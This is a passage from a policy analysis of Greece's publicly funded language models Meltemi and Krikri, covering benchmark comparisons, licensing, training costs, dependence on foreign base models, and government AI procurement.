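| Krikri 8B, tuned | 2.80 | 3.36 | 2.49 | 3.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.63 | 2.47 | 1.06 | 2.02 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 2.14 | 3.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.79 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.86 |

Krikri's training, mostly in standard Greek, taught it almost nothing about these dialects. It also gave the model no head start in learning them, since the tuned Llama beat the tuned Krikri in three of the four. Each dialect had few raters, from five for Pontic to nineteen for Cypriot, but the gap between tuned and untuned models is too wide for that to matter much.

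A small model can therefore match a frontier model in a dialect if it is given the right texts. ILSP is well placed to collect them, and doing so may be a better use of its expertise than competing on general knowledge. Commercial models can also lose abilities from one version to the next. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because later versions of Claude were worse at the dialects.

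### Whether small national models fall behind

The usual objection to models like Krikri is that a public institute can't keep up with companies that spend far more and release new models every few months. By the time a national model is ready, a general one may do the job better. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had already caught up with Meltemi.

ILSP responds that Krikri should be judged against models of similar size. Roussis and colleagues stress its efficiency and say this matters most where computing resources are limited. This is partly fair, because a school or hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines can't install Gemini 3 Flash and so gains nothing from Gemini's higher score. But it can install any other small open model, and Krikri now compares less favorably with models of its own size too.

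Gemma 2 9B, a general model from 2024, already scored close to Krikri in the tests by Mastrokostas and colleagues. Both averaged 45.8% on Greek medical exams, and they were within half a point of each other on civil-service exams. Newer models have since moved ahead. Giarelis and colleagues compared Krikri with Ministral 3 8B, a general model from Mistral AI dated December 2025 in its name, ten months after Krikri's launch. They then trained Ministral on 2,000 of their corrected questions and answers about Greece and called the result Maistros.

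| Test (% correct) | Krikri 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Maistros 8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GreekMMLU*, Greek subjects | 71.04 | 76.23 | 78.17 | 95.03 |
| Civil-service exams | 63.08 | 63.25 | 67.25 | 94.75 |
| Medical exams | 45.37 | 47.92 | 49.54 | 92.82 |
| Local school and professional exams | 50.54 | 54.17 | 58.70 | 88.77 |
| Practical common sense | 54.81 | 59.62 | 64.42 | 88.46 |
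| Favourite Reddit answers | 49.50 | 51.67 | 50.83 | 55.67 |

The scores on *GreekMMLU* differ from those in the earlier table because Giarelis and colleagues ran the open models in a compressed form that needs less memory and had them write out their answers. They treated all the small models alike, so the comparison among those models is fair.

Ministral beat Krikri on seven of the nine tests in the study, though sometimes narrowly. Krikri's result on the test of practical common sense is a particular problem for the cultural argument. The test asks questions about everyday life, about 40% of them specific to the region or culture, and offers two almost identical answers to each. Krikri did little better than chance. However, the testing method also affects the results here. EuroLLM, which had matched Krikri on the Greek subjects of *GreekMMLU*, fell 13 points behind it on the same subjects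 when it had to write out its answers.

So the objection holds for Krikri as a product, since it lost its lead in knowledge among small models within about a year. But Maistros improved on Ministral by a statistically significant margin in five of the nine tests. Like KIEFER's result on inflection, this suggests that further training on Greek material can still improve a good recent model. The largest gain, eight points, was on questions about finance, although Maistros's name and training data might suggest a focus on culture. On the Greek subjects of *GreekMMLU*, the gain was only two points.

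To keep that advantage, ILSP would have to repeat the work each time a much better base model appears. Athena Research Center's *LLMs Made in Greece* reports that Sokratis Sofianopoulos, one of the main developers of Meltemi and Krikri, told a business audience that such models require a high level of expertise and computing infrastructure.

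## Public control, open access and the cost of keeping up

A public body might accept a weaker model in return for more control over it. How much more control Krikri offers depends on what it is compared with. A ministry might want a model to summarise citizens' applications, which contain tax numbers, medical certificates and family details. It could send the files to a foreign company's online service, or it could run either Krikri or a general open-weight model such as Gemma on its own computers.

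| | Foreign online service | Gemma, run locally | Krikri, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes the files | The provider | The ministry | The ministry |
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The ministry has a copy | The ministry has a copy |
| Who can change the model | The provider | The ministry, within the licence | The ministry or ILSP, within the licence |
| Who made the base model | The provider | Google | Meta |
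| Who owns the computers | The provider or its cloud supplier | The ministry | The ministry |

A ministry gains control mostly by running a model locally. Its files stay on its own machines, and the model changes only when the ministry changes it. An online provider can promise by contract to keep data in the EU and not to train on it, but the ministry can't easily check. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also demand data that American companies store abroad. Because providers retire old models, an official may be unable to rerun a summary from two years ago to find out why it left something out.

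The worries about privacy and dependency in ILSP's 2023 slides are good reasons to use open weights, but addressing them doesn't require a Greek model. On those points, Gemma would serve the ministry as well as Krikri.

Krikri's own advantages are narrower. ILSP chose the Greek texts it was trained on, and the people who trained it are in Athens, where a ministry can ask them to fix a fault. If Gemma misreads a Greek pension form, Google is unlikely to retrain it, though ILSP could, because Gemma's weights are open. Krikri also needs fewer tokens for Greek than general models do, so the same machine can process more text. Its 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, which fits on a single good graphics card.

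A ministry that runs its own model also has to secure and test it. Roussis and colleagues did not systematically evaluate risks such as misinformation and the disclosure of sensitive information, so the ministry would have to test for these itself or pay someone else to.

Some Greek organisations already run open models on their own machines. The Greek Open Technologies Alliance (ΕΕΛΛΑΚ) promotes open software and data, and its *Tεχνική συνάντηση* (2026) announces a technical meeting on running such models locally, to be held in October 2026. The themes include control of data and independence from closed infrastructure. The programme mentions Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, but not Krikri, though some speakers may well have used it.

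### What the licences allow

ILSP released Meltemi under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use the model, change it, sell products based on it and pass it on, as long as they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed.

ILSP built Krikri from Llama, so it comes under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License. Schools, ministries and firms can use and adapt it for free, including commercially. But anyone who distributes it must display "Built with Llama", and any model they derive from it must have a name beginning with "Llama", which is why Krikri's full name is Llama-Krikri-8B. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need separate permission, but this affects no Greek organisation.

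Meta's acceptable use rules could matter more to a state, because they forbid military uses, although Meta has made exceptions for some governments. ILSP moved into defence in 2025, when it took charge of the translation task in ARCHER, an EU-funded project that evaluates language technology for military purposes. Before using Krikri, the Greek armed forces would have to find out whether Meta allowed it.

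In the same annual report, ILSP describes Krikri's licence as "permissive open-source". That is true of Meltemi's licence, but Krikri is under Meta's, which restricts what people may use the model for. Open-source licences, as programmers usually define them, have no such restrictions. Krikri is therefore less open than its predecessor, Meltemi, and than EuroLLM 9B, the European model that has about as much knowledge of Greece and uses the Apache licence.

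### What ILSP depends on

Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens before ILSP started work. ILSP's main training for Krikri added 110 billion tokens, less than 1% of that amount. Meta has disclosed little about its training data, so ILSP can describe only the data it added itself.

ILSP also depends on Meta for any successor built on Llama. Meta did not license its next generation, Llama 4, to individuals or companies based in the EU, so ILSP could not simply have repeated the procedure with the newer model. It could have switched to another supplier, as it did when it moved from Mistral for Meltemi to Llama for Krikri. Being able to switch makes ILSP less dependent on any one supplier, but it has to adapt the tokenizer and train the model again each time.

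ILSP used Nvidia processors in Amazon's cloud, which it accessed through the Greek research network GRNET. Much of the material for the chat version was also foreign. ILSP used about 856,000 pairs of instructions and answers in one stage of training and 638,000 in the next, then about 92,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Many of these came from English-language collections, including one from Microsoft, and Google's Gemma generated some of the Greek answers. For testing, ILSP also used Anthropic's Claude to correct the machine translation of one set of prompts.

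Every copy of Krikri would keep running if Amazon or Google stopped working with ILSP, so this dependence matters less to users than it might seem. But ILSP would have trouble making the next model, and Krikri lost its lead so quickly that people in Greece would soon notice the lack of a successor.

### What Krikri cost to train

Roussis and colleagues report that the main training took about 50 days on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, which works out to about 19,200 processor-hours (50 × 24 × 16). Rental prices vary widely between providers and contracts, and ILSP may have paid less than a commercial customer. The run would have cost $38,400 at $2 an hour, $76,800 at $4 and $192,000 at $10. Even the highest figure is less than 4% of the €5.3 million in competitive funding that ILSP reports for 2025.

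The calculation leaves out the preliminary training of the new tokens, the short last stage on selected texts, the chat training and any failed runs. It also excludes the use of general models to write synthetic data. Salaries probably cost more than the main run. Nine people wrote the paper, and if each had spent six months on Krikri at €3,000 a month, their salaries would total €162,000, though the time and pay are guesses made only to give a sense of scale. ILSP also pays for the computers behind its public chat site.

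Greek training text may also become more expensive. At a symposium in July 2026, ILSP's director, Vassilis Katsouros, called for a European approach to training data that pays creators fairly through collective management organisations, according to GRNET's *PHAROS AI Factory at the Greeks in AI Symposium 2026* (2026). That would be fairer to Greek writers and publishers, but the expense would be shared among fewer users than in a larger language community.

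ILSP's main answer on cost is that adapting a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, and the figures support this. At the speed of Krikri's training, processing 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.6 million processor-hours, or more than $10 million at $4 an hour. Adapting a larger base model would cost more, since the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Repeating Krikri's main training with a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 65,000 processor-hours and cost about $260,000 at the same hourly price. A public institute could afford that occasionally, but doing it every year, with enough staff for the work, would need a steady budget.

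### Upkeep and duplication

ILSP's colleagues have acknowledged these difficulties. At the business event in Thessaloniki in September 2025, Maria Giagkou, a language technology specialist at Athena, said the barriers for companies included high costs, the difficulty of adapting models to the language and a lack of training. According to Athena Research Center's summary, Sokratis Sofianopoulos, one of Krikri's developers, spoke of the need for "long-term sustainability strategies in a highly competitive field". Katsouros has also said that such systems consume growing amounts of computing power and energy.

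ILSP's reliance on competitive grants makes long-term maintenance harder. A grant can pay for a new model, but it usually has a fixed end. A ministry that builds a service on Krikri needs someone to maintain the model for as long as the service runs. If ILSP can't promise that, the ministry depends on the next round of grants instead of a company's business plans. The ministry would still have the weights, so it could hire a firm to take over.

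The objection about duplication is that others are already making open models that handle Greek. EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter version supports all 24 official EU languages, according to Técnico, the Lisbon engineering school where its lead researcher works. Greece could improve the Greek of a model like that and leave the rest of the upkeep to others.

ΕΕΛΛΑΚ is trying something close to this with Apertus. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *GlossAPI και Swiss AI Initiative* (2026) announced that the Swiss programme had granted it 50,000 processor-hours on the Alps supercomputer to improve Apertus's Greek. That is about 2.6 times as many hours as Krikri's main training took, though the processors differ. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ shares ILSP's premise, describing Greek as critical digital infrastructure, but chose to work on a multilingual model that others maintain. Apertus also has an advantage over Llama as a base, because its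 developers document their training data.

In November 2026 ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's director, Alexandros Melidis, argued that Greece's new computing power would benefit the country only to the extent that it also has open Greek data and open models it can inspect and improve. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ (2026) reports that GlossAPI, its open collection of Greek text, contains more than 56 billion tokens, about as many as ILSP gathered for Krikri. Both groups probably collected many of the same texts, which looks like wasted effort, but anyone can download GlossAPI, so it is useful to ILSP too.

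ILSP can reply that its data, tests and skills remain useful after a model goes out of date. It already shares data and tests with LLMs4EU, and Roussis and colleagues published three new Greek tests along with Krikri. Even a competitor benefits, as the model card for KIEFER's *Sophea-Titan-1-FP8* lists results on a set of medical questions that appears to be the one ILSP compiled. ILSP could have produced the data and tests without releasing a model of its own, but learning how to train one would have been much harder. The experience of training models is probably the best argument for having built Meltemi and Krikri, and it would also be valuable if Greece decided to back a multilingual model.

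### A larger Greek model from a private company

In July 2026 KIEFER, the Athens company behind the inflection test, released Sophea-Titan-1, an open-weight Greek model with 27 billion parameters. KIEFER argues that organisations running the model themselves can decide where they process sensitive data and can rely less on outside platforms, Naftemporiki reports. According to KIEFER's model card, Sophea-Titan-1 is based on Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and inherits that model's licence. The Naftemporiki article doesn't name the base model.

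KIEFER reports a score of 85.4% on 30 subjects of *GreekMMLU*, the exam benchmark on which Krikri scored 66.5% across all 45 subjects. The subjects and methods differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. The full model takes up about 54 gigabytes, while a compressed version takes up 29.4 gigabytes and scores almost the same, so a ministry could run it on one data-centre processor. KIEFER advises users to turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning because it makes the Greek worse.

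KIEFER's release weakens one of ILSP's original reasons for building Greek models. When ILSP began work on Meltemi, no company was offering an open Greek model. KIEFER now offers one with more than three times as many parameters as Krikri. The company may stop publishing its weights if that no longer suits its business, and a public institute has more reason to continue. Still, ILSP now has to explain what a publicly funded model offers that KIEFER's doesn't.

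The two organisations don't seem to coordinate much. In April 2026, two years after Meltemi launched, Protothema's *KIEFER AI Open Hackathon 2026* (2026) called an earlier KIEFER model, the 28-billion-parameter Sophea K1, "Greece's First Open-Source Large Language Model".

### Pharos and Daedalus

The Greek state is now helping to pay for computers on which ILSP could train its models without relying on Amazon. Pharos, one of the first seven "AI Factories" in the EU, gives companies, researchers and public bodies access to computing power, data and expert help. The Greek government shares the cost with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme. ILSP leads Pharos's work on language and culture, including the development of Greek language models.

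The computing core of Pharos is Daedalus, a supercomputer that GRNET is responsible for building. The OECD's *Ψηφιακός βοηθός του gov.gr* gives its budget as €58.9 million and its power as 89 petaflops, or 89 million billion calculations a second. The OECD entry gives an expected start of early 2026, while the International Trade Administration's *Greece National AI Strategy* gives only the year. Because Daedalus will also serve health, climate research and other fields, only part of its cost counts as spending on Greek models.

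Greek institutions have also begun to contribute data. GRNET's *The Hellenic Parliament is entering dynamically into the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the parliament as the first public body to give Pharos its archive and daily output for a Greek language model. A national programme is well placed to obtain such material, and a ministry might be more willing to share unpublished documents with a Greek public institute than with a foreign company. But if the parliament published its archive in a convenient form, every developer could use it, and general models would improve too.

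Euro2day reported in November 2026 that ILSP was preparing a new model within Pharos. Training it on Daedalus would give Greece control of the computers, but Greece would still depend on foreign base models unless ILSP trained from scratch, which would cost far more. For a European base model, ILSP could build on Apertus or on EuroLLM, which universities and private companies developed together, though these might be weaker than the best Chinese or American model.

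### Which AI the Greek state uses

mAigov, the state's best-known AI service, ran on American technology when it opened and may still do so. The assistant answers questions about public services on the government portal gov.gr. According to ered.gr's *New AI widget mAigov was launched to assist online public services*, the telecoms company OTE won the contract, Accenture and UBITECH carried out the work, and Microsoft supplied OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Parianos Typos' *Πρεμιέρα για τον AI ψηφιακό βοηθό του gov.gr* also reports that the assistant relied on Microsoft's OpenAI service. Digital Watch's *Greece advances digital transformation with AI, interoperability and cybersecurity measures* reports that mAigov has since handled more than 4.4 million queries.

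The government has since signed agreements with several foreign companies. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a memorandum with Greece that included a trial of ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, starting with teachers in upper-secondary schools. Twenty schools took part in the first round of training, which Migliorisi, in *Greece, ChatGPT enters schools*, describes as controversial. OpenAI says ChatGPT Edu supports compliance with EU data protection law. If the trial goes well, the programme is due to expand across the school system.

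According to the same announcement, the development minister, Takis Theodorikakos, signed a further agreement under which OpenAI would support Greek start-ups with technology and advice. A year later he told ILSP's anniversary audience that Greece could not be content to import technology. He may see no contradiction, since the start-ups would be Greek, but they would build on a foreign company's closed models.

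In November 2025 the Greek government signed a memorandum with Mistral AI on the use of AI in public administration (Greek Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ meeting with the Chief Executive Officer*, 2025). In February 2026 the interior ministry reached an agreement for Google to help train civil servants (Protothema, *New Ministry of Interior–Google partnership to boost AI skills*, 2026). OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral have also committed to making gov.gr easier to use for older and disabled people (Carassava, *Greece Secures AI Pledges from Tech Giants to Revamp Digital State Services*).

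Athena Research Center signed a memorandum with the digital governance ministry on AI in public administration on 18 May 2026 (Athena Research Center, *Signing of a Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026). Ten days later the ministry signed another with ElevenLabs, a foreign voice technology company. Athena Research Center (2026) describes the second agreement as a partnership on public services and the preservation of Greek dialects, in which the center will take part. The state seems to treat Greek research and foreign products as complementary.

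ILSP's own work for public bodies is mostly at the trial stage. With ASEP, the council that runs civil service recruitment, it built one pilot system that removes personal details from documents and another that answers citizens' questions. The second looks up passages in ASEP's rules and gives them to a language model to write the answer. ILSP also helped develop a prototype that drafts lesson plans for teachers on e-me, a Greek digital platform for schools. In describing these projects, ILSP doesn't say whether they use Krikri or another model. A Greek law of 2026 provides for a register of AI systems in the public sector, which could make the choice of model easier to trace.

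Krikri would be a reasonable candidate for the ASEP assistant, which works with Greek rules and can look up the facts it needs. It is a poor fit for mAigov because ILSP designed it for Greek and English, while the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs says mAigov answers in all 24 official EU languages and Albanian.
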